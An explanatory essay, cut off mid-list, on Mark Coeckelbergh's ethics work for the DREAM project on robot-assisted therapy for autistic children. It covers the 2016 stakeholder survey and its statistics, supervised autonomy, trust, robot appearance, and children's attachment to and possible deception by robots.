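# Mark Coeckelbergh on the ethics of robot-assisted therapy for autistic children

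## The DREAM project and the 2016 survey

Mark Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher of technology who writes on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. From 2014 he worked on the ethics of DREAM, a European research project that developed a robot to help therapists teach social skills to autistic children. He and his colleagues, including the psychologists Cristina Pop and Ramona Simut, surveyed families and therapists, whom philosophers writing about such robots had usually not consulted. They published the results in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2016, concluding that people broadly approve of robots in autism therapy, provided that the robot does not replace the therapist.

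### Why anyone tried robots

Autism spectrum disorder (ASD), the diagnostic name for autism, is defined by lasting difficulties with social communication, together with restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. In applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a widespread therapy for autistic children, the therapist breaks a skill into small steps, prompts the child to try one, rewards a correct response, and repeats this until the child manages without the prompt. ABA has critics, including autistic adults. But in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Social and Emotional Abilities of Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2014), Pop (Costescu), one of the survey's authors, reviewed the research and judged intensive early programmes based on ABA the most effective treatment to date. She also noted that most of the work is repetitive and one-to-one, and that therapists burn out.

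One argument for robot-assisted therapy, in which a robot takes part in exercises with the child, is that it saves labour, since a robot can repeat a prompt in the same tone fifty times. The other argument rests on assumptions about autistic children. According to Peca, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism Disorders*, the field assumes that autistic people understand physical objects better than the social world, respond better to feedback from a computer than from a person, and are more interested in treatment that involves technology. While a human face moves constantly and its meaning shifts with context, a robot with a few unvarying expressions gives a child much less to decode. The hope was that a robot would be social enough to practise with but enough like an object to be comfortable.

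The effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy was still an assumption at the time. Small studies had recorded more attention and engagement when a robot was present, and sometimes imitation or turn-taking that the researchers had not seen before. Some of this could have been due to the robot's novelty. Peca and colleagues add that there was little evidence on whether children carried the new skills over to other people, which is the purpose of the therapy. They wanted clinicians to treat the method as experimental until researchers had run and replicated rigorous trials.

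### What DREAM set out to do

DREAM stands for Development of Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders. The project began in spring 2014, was planned to last 54 months, and ran until 2019. The European Commission funded it under its Seventh Framework Programme. The project's page *The DREAM Consortium* lists seven partners: the universities of Skövde in Sweden, Babeș-Bolyai in Romania, and Plymouth, Portsmouth and De Montfort in England, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium, and Aldebaran Robotics, the company that made the robot. Psychologists at Babeș-Bolyai led the clinical work, which took place in Cluj with the help of a local autism association.

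The robot was NAO, which is human-shaped, 58 centimetres tall and weighs about five kilograms. It has two cameras, four microphones and touch sensors. Its face has two lit eyes and a small square mouth, but no nose or ears. The DREAM project's *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* (2017) compares it to a small astronaut. NAO had no Romanian voice, so the team played recordings of a human speaker with sound effects added.

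The therapists used NAO to train three skills on which a good deal of later social learning depends:

- *Imitation.* The child copies the partner, in four stages of increasing difficulty. At first the child uses real objects (driving a toy car, drinking from a cup, flying a plane, smelling a flower). Then a plain wooden cylinder has to stand in for each of them. After that come arm movements with sounds and no object at all, and finally gestures that express happiness, sadness, fear and anger.
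- *Joint attention*, meaning that two people attend to the same thing. Two objects stand on a table in front of the child. The partner looks at one of them, or looks and points, or looks, points and speaks, and the therapist watches whether the child follows.
- *Turn-taking.* Child and robot share a touchscreen and take turns at a sorting game, for instance moving a sad or a happy face into the right category.

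In earlier studies, a hidden operator usually controlled the robot while the child believed it acted alone, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". This saves no labour because it requires an extra person. DREAM aimed to have the robot act partly on its own while a therapist watched and could step in. The project called this "supervised autonomy" and the therapy built on it "robot-enhanced therapy".

Coeckelbergh worked on the DREAM project's ethics team at De Montfort University in Leicester, with the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson and with Kutoma Wakunuma. The team wrote the project's *Robot Ethics Manual* (2015) to guide the partners, circulated a preliminary white book a year later and delivered the final one in 2017. Richardson and Coeckelbergh were jointly responsible for both versions. On his website, in *FP7 DREAM*, Coeckelbergh called the robot's autonomy a key issue, because the more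 a robot does by itself, the less control parents, therapists and designers have over what happens between it and the child, and the harder it becomes to say who is responsible. He also asked whether parents would be happy to leave a child in the robot's hands. The survey raised versions of these worries with people who might face them.

### How the survey worked

The team wrote an online questionnaire in English, Romanian and Dutch. Respondents watched a one-minute video introducing social robots, then rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Many of the statements began "It is ethically acceptable that...", and the survey measured ethical acceptability by how far respondents agreed with them. It did not measure whether respondents had good reasons for their answers or would choose the therapy for a particular child.

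The researchers sought parents and therapists in Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and England (Peca and colleagues add the United States). They wrote to people in the databases of their earlier studies and posted messages on blogs, on Facebook and in the newsletters and websites of autism organisations. Of the 416 people who took part, the team excluded 22 for incomplete answers, leaving 394.

Only 23% of the participants were parents of autistic children, and 17% were therapists or teachers of autistic children. Peca and colleagues labelled the other 60%, about 236 people, "others" and describe them as having no direct involvement with autistic children. These people presumably came across the survey link through some connection to autism organisations or robotics research. The researchers acknowledge that young people, women and the highly educated were overrepresented in the sample.

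The number of answers also varies by question. The percentages published for the item on human-looking robots fit a total of 343 answers, not 394, and the comparison by experience with robots includes only about 200 people. This does not necessarily bias the results, but 394 is an upper limit on the number of respondents for most of them.

People answered the survey between 2012 and 2015, probably around the time DREAM started, though the evidence for the date is indirect. The ethics commission of the University of Twente, where Coeckelbergh worked before De Montfort, approved the survey. The funding came from DREAM and from a Romanian grant for exploring robot-assisted therapy, which has a 2011 reference number. The team consulted the European opinion data that they use for comparison in November 2012, and the journal had accepted the article by 2015. The date matters because DREAM's clinical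 work had not yet produced results, so respondents were judging a prospect and a short video.

### What people accepted

In the 2016 survey, 85% of respondents agreed that using social robots in therapy for autistic children is ethically acceptable, and the same share accepted social robots in healthcare generally. A robot that monitors the child's progress and helps with diagnosis was acceptable to 84%. Approval was much lower for robots that replace therapists and for children coming to see the robot as a friend.

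Data protection worried respondents less than one might have expected. In the survey, 78% accepted that the robot records and stores information while it interacts with the child, and 6% disagreed. The DREAM project suggested in the white book that perhaps people do not associate robots with privacy problems in the way they do computers. That may be so, but the survey item is weak evidence for it. The ethics team's own list of privacy concerns covers who has access to the data, how securely it is stored and who it is passed to, and the statement that respondents rated mentions none of these. A parent who is content for a robot to log how often a child followed its gaze might object strongly to a manufacturer keeping video of the session. The 78% figure shows that people accept recording as part of therapy, which therapists already do with pen and paper, but not the terms on which they would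 accept it. The project adds in the white book that the 6% deserve attention.

### The gap with Eurobarometer

The researchers found the 85% "somewhat surprising" because European opinion had looked hostile. *Public Attitudes Towards Robots* (2012), a Eurobarometer survey of 26,751 people across the 27 countries then in the European Union, found that 60% wanted to ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Only 4% thought such care should be a priority for robotics.

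The white book gives a few reasons why one survey found 60% for a ban and the other 85% in favour. The video explained what a social robot is, whereas Eurobarometer respondents had to imagine one. People will accept a robot if it benefits a therapy. Demand for new therapies is also high among families of autistic children, so "the autism community" is "far more positive" than the public.

Much of the gap comes from comparing different questions. Eurobarometer treated healthcare and care as separate areas, and the 60% who wanted a ban were answering about care. For healthcare, 27% across the EU wanted one. The split was similar in Britain, where 61% would ban robots from care and 30% from healthcare, according to figures from the same survey quoted in Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots*. An 85% approval rate for robots in healthcare is less surprising beside the EU's 27%,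 although not wanting a ban is weaker than finding robots acceptable. Autism therapy falls between the two areas because it is a health intervention for children with a disability. Much depends on whether respondents picture a robot in charge of a child or a robot on the table between a child and a therapist, and the video presumably helped to settle that.

Self-selection explains some of the rest. Arras and Cerqui surveyed 2,000 visitors to the robotics pavilion at a Swiss national exhibition and found that 71% would accept personal robots in daily life. Peca and colleagues attribute the contrast with Eurobarometer partly to the visitors being younger, better educated and more interested in science. Their own results should be discounted for the same reason, since their respondents were also young and highly educated, and some came from a database of people who had already taken part in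 the group's research.

Opinion may also have changed. In the preliminary version of the DREAM project's *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* (2016), the ethics team cites a 2015 European survey as evidence that attitudes had "softened significantly". The figures cited, such as the 72% who think robots are good for society because they help people, concern robots in general, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to robots in care or therapy.

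### Do the people closest to the children agree?

The companion paper by Peca and colleagues, which appeared in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in June 2016 and counts Coeckelbergh among its seven authors, analyses the answers by group. It sorts the items into three subscales. *Acceptability for use* covers robots as tools in therapy, including monitoring and recording. *Acceptability of human-like interaction* covers robots that relate to children somewhat as people do. *Acceptability of non-human appearance* covers robots that look like animals, objects or imaginary creatures. Each respondent gets an average score from 1 to 5 on each subscale, where 4 corresponds to "agree". (Judging from the reported differences in total scores, the subscales contain five, four and three items.)

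The table lists the group differences that Peca and colleagues report as statistically significant. The effect size *d* is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Subscale | Groups | Mean scores | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Parents / uninvolved respondents | 3.95 / 4.19 | 0.33 |
| Use | No experience with robots / specific experience | 3.81 / 4.40 | 0.905 |
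| Use | Women / men | 4.08 / 4.30 | 0.34 |
| Human-like interaction | No experience / specific experience | 2.98 / 3.47 | 0.61 |
| Human-like interaction | Women / men | 3.12 / 3.43 | 0.33 |
| Non-human appearance | No experience / specific experience | 3.45 / 4.08 | 0.78 |
| Non-human appearance | Women / men | 3.65 / 4.05 | 0.50 |

Older respondents also scored lower on acceptability for use, but the correlation was weak (−0.19), with age accounting for less than 4% of the variation. Education made no difference on any subscale. Parents, therapists and others did not differ significantly on human-like interaction or on appearance.

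The parents' result bears most directly on the claim that stakeholders, meaning anyone the therapy affects or involves, approve. Parents made up 23% of the sample, and 15% of all respondents did not agree, so from the 85% figure alone, nearly two-thirds of the parents could in principle have withheld their agreement. Their subscale mean of 3.95, with a standard deviation of 0.76, makes this very unlikely, because it indicates that they mostly agreed. On this evidence, parents approve of robots as tools in therapy, though somewhat less warmly than people with no autistic child in their lives.

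The finding that parents responded somewhat less warmly than uninvolved respondents should be treated with caution. It has a *p*-value of 0.04 and is one of fifteen group comparisons in the paper (five characteristics on three subscales). Across fifteen independent tests, the chance of at least one result at this level would be roughly one in two even if no real differences existed. The findings on age and experience with robots are much better supported for acceptability for use. Peca and colleagues call the parents' result "extremely important" and suggest that emotional involvement and a greater sense of responsibility make people more cautious, or that parents fear a robot will isolate their child further. These are reasonable guesses, but the difference should be replicated first.

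If the difference is real, though, it counts against the white book's explanation for the Eurobarometer gap. If the autism community were especially keen on robots because it needs new therapies, parents should score higher than uninvolved respondents, but they score lower. The high overall approval must then be due more to the wording, the video and the kind of person who answers an online questionnaire about robots than to any special enthusiasm among families.

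Experience with robots shows the largest effect in the paper. Peca and colleagues write that specific experience "increases" acceptance. Developers would like this to be true, since it implies that familiarity will reduce resistance, but a single survey cannot establish it. People who already like robots are more likely to seek them out, work with them or volunteer for studies that involve them, and the group recruited some respondents from its own past studies. The result does show that the approval rate is sensitive to the mix of respondents. The rate would have been higher with more robot users in the sample, and probably lower if the sample had consisted of parents who had never encountered a robot.

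An earlier survey by two of the same researchers, Costescu and David, gives some indication of how much lower. They asked about social robots in mental health services for children, and Peca and colleagues summarise their 2014 results. Of the parents, 54.2% agreed that the robots could enhance therapy and diagnosis. Asked about robots taking care of children, 29.2% of participants agreed and 37.4% disagreed. The first question concerns effectiveness, not ethics, so the 54% is not directly comparable with the 85%. A parent can think a therapy permissible but doubt that it works. Such a parent would not object to the robot but would not ask for it either, and the 2016 survey counts them as approving.

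A later survey, *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (2024), asked 1,092 European citizens which functions of a care robot they would support and which they saw as a threat to its trustworthiness. The researchers also examined whether acceptance depends on how vulnerable the person receiving care seems to be. The DREAM group could hardly isolate this variable because its questions on therapy all concerned autistic children.

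## Replacing therapists, trust and supervised autonomy

Most respondents in the 2016 survey approved of robots in autism therapy, but many objected to robots that replace therapists. That objection can combine four separate issues. A robot *replaces* a therapist if it does work that a therapist would otherwise do. It acts *without an operator* if nobody is choosing its words and movements, and *without supervision* if nobody is watching who could stop it. The fourth issue is whether people *trust* it. A teleoperated robot has no autonomy because a person controls it remotely, but a clinic could still use one to replace its therapist with a cheaper operator in another town. A robot that runs by itself may replace nobody if the therapist sits beside the child throughout.

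### One session under three kinds of control

Suppose a boy sits across a table from the robot NAO, with a toy plane between them. NAO turns its head to the plane and points. The boy looks past the plane at the door, and NAO wrongly praises him for following its gaze. Applied behaviour analysis works by rewarding correct responses, so a child who keeps getting praised for looking at the door will not learn joint attention.

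Under teleoperation, a human operator decides when the robot praises the child and presses a button to trigger it. If the praise is a mistake, the operator and the therapist in charge are both responsible, as they would be for any other lapse in a session.

Under supervised autonomy, cameras estimated where the boy was looking, software wrongly classed his response as correct and proposed praise, and the therapist let the proposal through. She is responsible for the praise because she could have stopped it. But she may have had only a second or two to decide, she was also watching the boy, and the error came from software she did not write. How much blame she deserves depends on how long she had and how clearly the screen showed what the robot was about to do. Her past experience also matters, because a therapist who has accepted two hundred correct proposals will probably check the next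 one less closely.

Under full autonomy, the software decides and nobody reviews the decision. Responsibility then falls on the manufacturer, the clinic that bought the robot and the therapist who left the room, although none of them decided to praise the boy. In its white book, the DREAM project's ethics team asks how humans, who are still responsible, can exercise that responsibility if they neither control nor supervise the robot. The team also discusses a 2016 draft report to the European Parliament, led by Mady Delvaux, which proposed making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" obliged to make good any damage they cause. Such a status might settle who pays for the damage, but it would leave open who should have noticed that the boy was looking at the door.

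### How many people oppose replacement

In the survey, 44% of respondents disagreed that social robots may ethically replace therapists in teaching autistic children skills such as imitation. The rest accepted replacement or took no side. 84% tended to agree with using a robot to support the interaction between therapist and child rather than replace the therapist.

The DREAM project concludes from these two results that most participants want robots to support therapy without replacing anyone. The 84% shows a strong preference for support, but people can prefer support and still tolerate replacement. If the same people answered both items, the 84% who favoured a supporting robot and the 56% who did not oppose a replacing one must overlap by at least 40% of participants. A large minority think replacement is wrong.

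The statement also doesn't specify how much the robot takes over. "Teaching skills" could mean drilling a single gesture or delivering the whole course of therapy. DREAM's own robot falls between the two. In the project's clinical studies, two people worked with the child during standard treatment, one as the child's partner in the exercise and the other as a mediator between them. In the robot sessions, NAO took the partner's place and the mediator stayed. The team maintains that its system does not replace the therapist. That is true of the person in charge, but NAO did take over a role that a human had filled.

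Why people object is less clear. The DREAM project speculates that they see therapy as a human activity and think humans should keep the role of therapist. The ethics team distinguishes two concerns about replacing people in healthcare generally, that it eliminates jobs and that it makes care cold. Supervised autonomy does little to protect jobs if one therapist ends up covering several children. It helps prevent cold care only if the therapist can attend to the child and not mainly to a screen. Some people may also fear that the child will become attached to the robot.

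Some parents the team interviewed suspected that services favour technology because it needs fewer resources. The team expected robot therapy to cost more for now, since it requires the robot, a computer, sensors and sometimes an extra person to control the robot from behind the scenes.

Participants in Costescu and David's earlier survey also supported robots that assist therapy more than robots that take care of children. Peca and colleagues interpret this as approval of robots as a therapist's tool and concern about using them without the therapist present. But a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed with robots taking care of children, so indecision was nearly as common as opposition.

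### Safety and trust

The 2016 survey asked whether it is safe for autistic children to interact with a social robot, with and without a therapist's supervision. It also asked whether a robot could hurt a child, for instance by falling on them, whether children could safely touch and hug it, and whether respondents would trust a robot that moves around or one that stays put. Respondents were also asked whether robots should respond to the child autonomously, "without an operator". The DREAM project's white book gives no percentages for these items. It reports only that many respondents preferred a therapist to supervise the interaction and a person to operate the robot remotely.

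The questions rest on a distinction between "objective" safety, which engineers establish by experiment, and perceived or "subjective" safety. A robot that passes every test can still frighten a parent, and one that seems harmless can have a hinge that traps fingers. In the survey, Coeckelbergh and his co-authors give two arguments for taking perceptions into account. The practical argument is that people will not use a robot that makes them uneasy. They lean towards the philosophical argument, which is that scientific knowledge is itself a way of seeing, so experts' views should not automatically take priority over those of lay people.

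The practical argument is enough for physical safety. The philosophical argument goes too far if it means that a parent's impression counts as evidence about whether a five-kilogram robot will tip over. It is more persuasive about which risks are worth taking and for what benefit, because engineers have no special authority on that.

Coeckelbergh had already examined trust in *Can we trust robots?* (2012), where he develops a social account in which trust is largely already present in people's relationships. This account puts less weight on choice and control than a familiar one that treats trust as an individual's decision about whether to risk relying on someone. He holds that robots are neither human nor mere tools, and that people can still evaluate trust in them by their function, appearance and place in social relations. He also recommends adjusting the robot's appearance and what people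 expect of it.

On this account, the survey's questions about trusting a robot seem rather limited, because they treat trust as a choice about a machine. A parent in a clinic is dealing with a therapist they know, who uses a robot. One parent in the white book's interviews said that the person working with the robot must know the principles of classic therapy, which is a condition on the therapist. If a parent accepts the robot because the therapist can stop it, supervision has made the arrangement trustworthy without giving the parent any reason to trust the robot itself.

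Therapists need to trust the robot's reading of the child, because they have to decide whether to act on it. Peca and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that trust in robots depends more on performance, such as reliability and false alarms, than on attributes such as personality or human likeness. The system's accuracy therefore probably matters to therapists at least as much as having an override button.

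### From the survey to supervised autonomy

The survey's authors recommend avoiding the replacement of therapists and using robots with supervised autonomy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People accept robots in autism therapy.
2. Many oppose robots that replace therapists, and most prefer robots that support them.
3. Many want a therapist to supervise the session.
4. A robot with supervised autonomy supports the therapist, who stays in the room and can intervene.
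5. So therapists and researchers should give the robot supervised autonomy at most, which is likely to create more trust and improve the therapy.

The survey supports the first three steps, with the reservations above about the 44%. The part of the fourth step about supervision is true by definition, but whether the robot replaces anyone depends on staffing.

The survey supports this recommendation less directly than it seems to, because many respondents preferred teleoperation, which gives the robot less autonomy than supervised autonomy does. That preference is consistent with recommending supervised autonomy "at most", but it is not a reason to build a robot with supervised autonomy, as DREAM set out to do. Coeckelbergh and his co-authors could plausibly answer that the questionnaire contrasted autonomy with having an operator, so respondents who wanted someone able to step in may have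 chosen the operator for that reason. But that contrast also means that the survey did not directly test support for supervised autonomy.

Serge Thill, Pop and colleagues had already proposed supervised autonomy in *Robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorders with (partially) autonomous control* (2012), before most of the survey answers can have come in, so the idea did not come from the survey. Pop is an author of both papers. They argued that remote control takes too much human work to be sustainable, and that a more autonomous robot would reduce the workload and make sessions more consistent. Full autonomy was out of reach because the robot's actions have to suit the aims of the therapy and the state of the child, and no set of rules for choosing them is perfect. These practical reasons are good ones and do not depend on the survey. A further reason, from the survey, is that stakeholders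 are unlikely to accept more autonomy than this.

Elbeleidy (2023) questions the direction of research on socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction. Researchers often assume that these robots should be autonomous, so they overlook how people operate them and who should do it. In practice, therapists teleoperate them. If therapists do so by choice, the respondents who preferred teleoperation were closer to clinical practice than the engineers were. However, participants in a public discussion held by DREAM's ethics team in Leicester in February 2017 worried about operators whom users do not know about. Teleoperation may therefore be acceptable only when the operator is visible to users.

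The final claim, that supervised autonomy will improve the therapy, is about outcomes, so an opinion survey cannot establish it, however large the majority. *A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism*, which covers 38 articles from 2010 to 2019, recommends supervised robots in very similar terms, to create trust and improve the quality of therapy, but repeating the recommendation does not strengthen it. A trial could test the claim by giving children the same robot exercises with and without a supervising therapist, and measuring what they learn and how much their parents trust the arrangement.

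### What DREAM built

DREAM's *Development of Robot-Enhanced therapy for children with AutisM spectrum disorders* describes robots that can "operate autonomously for limited periods" while a psychotherapist supervises. The child sits at a table fitted with three cameras and two Kinect sensors, which measure depth. The software uses their data to estimate where the child is looking, track joint movement, follow the toys on the table, and analyse speech and facial expressions.

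The software then uses classifiers (programs that sort observations into categories) to estimate from the data the probability that the child is showing each of a set of behaviours. The team trained the classifiers on sessions that therapists had labelled by hand. The software combines the probabilities with the history of the session to infer how engaged and motivated the child is and how well the exercise is going.

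The system chooses NAO's next action by following a step-by-step script that therapists have written. If the child loses interest, it pauses the script and looks for an action that might re-engage them. A separate layer of the software produces blinking, small movements and shifts of gaze so that the robot appears alive between exercises. Each proposed action appears on the therapist's screen, where she can reject it and select another before NAO carries it out. The team also developed a way for the system to learn from these corrections, which should improve its proposals and let the therapist intervene less often.

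A veto before the robot acts is stricter than the white book's supervised autonomy, in which the therapist watches and intervenes if necessary. In the example of the boy and the door, a veto can prevent the mistaken praise, while a therapist who can only interrupt has to correct it afterwards. A veto also demands constant attention, which reduces the labour savings that motivated autonomy. Having the robot learn from corrections could ease this tension, but the therapist would then have to watch for rare errors, which people are generally bad at.

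Not every part of the system was reliable. Under realistic conditions, it recognised facial expressions correctly about 64% of the time. The team found this better than competing methods and noted that children often show several emotions at once. Still, a therapist could hardly leave a system unsupervised if it misreads more than a third of expressions.

Four therapists who had worked with the system for an average of six months answered questions by email. On five-point scales, they rated it useful (4.1 on average) and easy to use (4.2), but disagreed more about how easy it was to learn, with scores from 2 to 5. They considered it safe and said that automatic detection of behaviour could lighten their work, but wanted more accurate recognition and a simpler system. Four people working within the project are too few to show that therapists in general would trust it. However, they had used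 the system, whereas most survey respondents were judging from a video.

### What the clinical studies found

The first phase used a teleoperated NAO with 11 autistic children aged three to five. Each child had six to eight sessions without feedback, to establish a starting level, and then eight sessions with a human partner and eight with the robot in random order. Results differed by skill:

- *Turn-taking.* Robot sessions seemed to do as well as human ones or better, especially for children who started with low skills.
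- *Joint attention.* Most children did about equally well with either partner. They did better when the robot gave more prompts.
- *Imitation.* Most children already performed well at the start, and the robot added nothing.

The children showed more interest in the robot than in the human partner. Both helpful and problematic behaviour seemed to occur more often with the robot, so greater engagement was not purely a benefit.

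The second phase tested the supervised autonomous system in a randomised trial against standard human treatment. The team recruited 27 children, and 21 had completed the full protocol when it reported results in 2019. For children without final scores, it used the last score available. Over time, the children improved at imitation and all three turn-taking tasks, but not at joint attention. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Clinicians' ratings of autism symptoms on a standard observation scale also fell in both groups, although this result is based on six children in the standard group and five in the robot group.

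The trial was too small to support the team's conclusion that robot-enhanced therapy performs on a par with human therapy. Even with an equal split of the 27 children, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference were about 1.1 standard deviations or more, larger than the conventional threshold for a large effect. A moderate advantage for human therapists, or for the robot, could easily have gone unnoticed. Both groups received treatment, so practice and ordinary development may also explain part of the improvement. The trial gives some reassurance that the robot was not drastically worse, but it cannot show that supervision improves the therapy, because every child in the robot group had a supervised robot.

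Critics doubt that the wider field has done better. In Disability Scoop's *Why Robots Are Not Effective Autism Support Tools*, the researcher Naba Rizvi writes that "even clinicians are not convinced of their effectiveness" and that robots may harm the skills they are meant to develop. The children's scores in DREAM rose or held steady, which does not support the claim of harm. But the results do not refute it either, because the exercises measured performance in the therapy room, and Rizvi's concern extends to the child's skills outside it.

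The full system was also too technically demanding for most clinics and schools, so the team made a simplified version for tablets. A caregiver monitors NAO and controls the activities from one tablet while the child uses another.

### Usefulness and generated speech

A later survey suggests that autonomy may not be the main obstacle to adoption. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* reports the views of 123 caregivers, professionals and autistic adults on training emotional skills with Pepper, a human-shaped robot with a built-in tablet, or with a tablet alone. Of the respondents, 58% showed high acceptance of the robot, but all groups preferred the tablet. The best predictor of whether people intended to use the robot was how useful they thought it was, and they were mainly concerned about the effort of introducing it into therapy. The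 2016 survey did not offer a tablet as an alternative, so its respondents could have found a supervised robot acceptable and still seen no reason to choose it over a cheaper device.

DREAM's kind of supervision also depends on the robot having a limited repertoire. NAO played recorded speech and followed scripts, so a therapist could know every line before the session began. A robot that runs on a language model, the type of software behind chatbots, can compose a new sentence each time the child speaks. If the therapist reads each sentence before the robot says it, the reply is delayed, which is a problem in exercises that train the timing of conversation. If she hears it when the child does, she can stop the robot from continuing but cannot withdraw what it has said. A veto remains practical if the model only chooses among lines that therapists have approved, but the robot then loses most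 of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

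## Robot appearance, attachment and friendship

Even with a therapist in charge, parents may worry about what the robot looks like and what their child comes to feel for it. Respondents to the 2016 survey judged whether it is ethically acceptable to make social robots that look like animals, objects, imaginary creatures or humans. They accepted animal shapes most readily and human shapes least.

| Robot looks like | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Answers |
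|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal | 75% | 14% | 11% | 342 |
| An object | 67% | 20% | 13% | 342 |
| An imaginary creature | 63% | 22% | 15% | 343 |
| A human | 55% | 23% | 21% | 343 |

The DREAM project's white book gives 74% for animals and 66% for objects, apparently because it cuts off the decimals instead of rounding. Judging from the published percentages, about 50 of the 394 respondents skipped each item. Of the 45% who did not accept the human shape, only about half objected to it, and the rest were neutral.

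### How precise the figures are

For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agree and n is the number of answers. For the human shape, this would be 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/343), or about 5 percentage points, for a range of roughly 50% to 61%.

That margin covers only random sampling error, and these respondents selected themselves. If 65% of people who like robots accepted human-looking ones, against 45% of everyone else, and each group made up half the population, the true figure would be 55%. But if the robot enthusiasts were three times as likely to fill in the questionnaire, the survey result would be 60%. A sample ten times as large would give the same result with a smaller margin. The result is also uncertain because 51 of the 394 respondents skipped the question. Depending on how they would have answered, acceptance of the human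 shape among all respondents could be anywhere from 48% to 61%.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. The same people rated all four shapes, so a general liking for robots would raise every figure but preserve much of the 20-point gap between animals and humans. The gap of under four points between objects and imaginary creatures is too small to mean much.

### Why animals might seem safer

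Coeckelbergh and his co-authors conclude from their survey that animal-shaped (zoomorphic) robots may be less problematic than robots that look too much like humans. They conjecture that parents and therapists may fear a human-looking robot will replace people in the child's life, whereas few people worry that a pet will do so. They also suggest that respondents may expect an animal-shaped robot to do better at the social part of therapy than one that looks like an object or an imaginary creature.

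The data cannot confirm any of this, because the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons. The pet conjecture alone does not fit the ranking very well. A box-like robot is a less plausible substitute for a person than a robot dog, yet objects scored eight points lower than animals. Explaining that gap requires the second suggestion, about social usefulness, but the two suggestions together could explain almost any ranking that puts humans last.

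Other explanations could account for why some people reject human-shaped robots but accept animal-shaped ones. The roboticist Masahiro Mori's "uncanny valley" hypothesis holds that robots that look almost human make people uneasy, and this unease need not involve any thought of replacement. Some respondents may also have been familiar with an animal-like robot. Several of the survey's authors had already worked with Probo, a huggable robot that resembles an imaginary animal, so respondents who came from their earlier studies may have met it. Checking whether the people who reject only human shapes also object to robots replacing therapists would partly test these explanations.

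Even if the conjecture describes respondents correctly, they may be wrong about animal-like robots. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey (2010) describe three studies of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The studies drew on forum posts by 182 owners and on play sessions with 80 preschoolers and 72 older children. Most participants treated AIBO as a social companion, and children in both age groups said that it could be their friend. These were not studies of autism therapy, but they suggest that a child may befriend a robot dog even if a parent chose it to prevent friendship with a machine.

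### What respondents may have feared

Only 43% of respondents accepted that autistic children might come to see a robot as a friend as a result of therapy, and 40% accepted that they might become attached to it. The white book interprets this as worry, and adds that people may expect a child who is too attached to be distressed when the robot is gone. Some respondents surely were worried, but many of those who didn't accept these outcomes may have been undecided, as they were about the human shape.

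Suppose a five-year-old girl has eight sessions with NAO and cries when her mother says the robot isn't coming back. She could be crying for at least four reasons.

She may simply have enjoyed the sessions. *Adherence and acceptability of a robot-assisted Pivotal Response Treatment protocol for children* reports that autistic children aged three to eight rated their mood as positive after 86.6% of sessions and gave the robot high likability scores in 79.4%. Those are good results for a therapy that depends on motivation, but they do not indicate how a child will react to the robot's removal. If the girl cheers up when someone offers another game, she probably enjoyed the robot without becoming attached to it.

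She may be attached to NAO, in the sense that she has a bond with this particular thing, seeks it out and misses it. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that young children can have trouble sleeping without a favourite cuddly toy and become distraught if they lose it. Hardly anyone considers that unethical. The respondents who rejected attachment to a robot must have objected to something more, perhaps that adults introduced this bond deliberately and will end it on a schedule.

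A child may think of NAO as a friend, and so also believe that the relationship goes both ways. She might ask whether NAO is lonely without her. But what children say about a robot may not show how they see it. In another AIBO study that Sharkey and Sharkey describe, preschoolers gave similar answers about whether the robot and a stuffed dog had mental states, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times.

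Finally, she may depend on the robot, so that she takes turns with NAO but no longer with her brother. This is the most serious possibility because it would defeat the therapy's purpose, which is to help her with people.

Her tears are consistent with all four. She might also be upset by the change in routine, as autistic children often are, or by losing the therapist, who leaves her life on the same day. The right response also differs between the four cases. An attached child needs warning and a proper goodbye, while a child who believes that NAO misses her needs an explanation. For a dependent child, the therapist should have brought other people into the exercises much earlier. The survey's items on friendship and attachment do not distinguish these cases, so the 40% and 43% do not show which outcome respondents wanted therapists to prevent.

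### Does the robot deceive the child?

People can become attached to a machine without believing anything false about it. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) mentions adults who became attached to bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), a field study with older adults, likewise lists emotional deception and emotional attachment as two concerns. Friendship is harder to separate from deception, because a child who thinks that NAO likes her is mistaken. Coeckelbergh had written about this before he joined DREAM.

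Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good*, argues that ethics should focus less on what goes on inside robots and more on how they appear to people. He assumes that a robot's effect on people depends on its appearance in interaction. Existing robots feel nothing, yet people talk and act as if some of them did. He also assumes that ethics should ask whether living with robots contributes to good human lives, which people learn largely through experience and imagination rather than by applying rules fixed in advance. On this view, a robot's shape matters morally. The survey has a weakness by this standard, because how the robot appears to the child using it should count most, and the respondents were mostly adults imagining that from a one-minute video.

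In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), Coeckelbergh divides the accusation of deception into three claims and answers each:

1. *The robot intends to deceive.* Intention requires consciousness, which current robots lack. Designers usually want natural interaction, and deceiving young children on purpose is not always wrong, since nobody objects to films with talking rabbits.
2. *Its emotions are not real.* If this means that they are artificial, it is true but often irrelevant, because people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games. If it means that they express no inner self, it relies on a modern Romantic ideal of human emotion that many cultures have done without.
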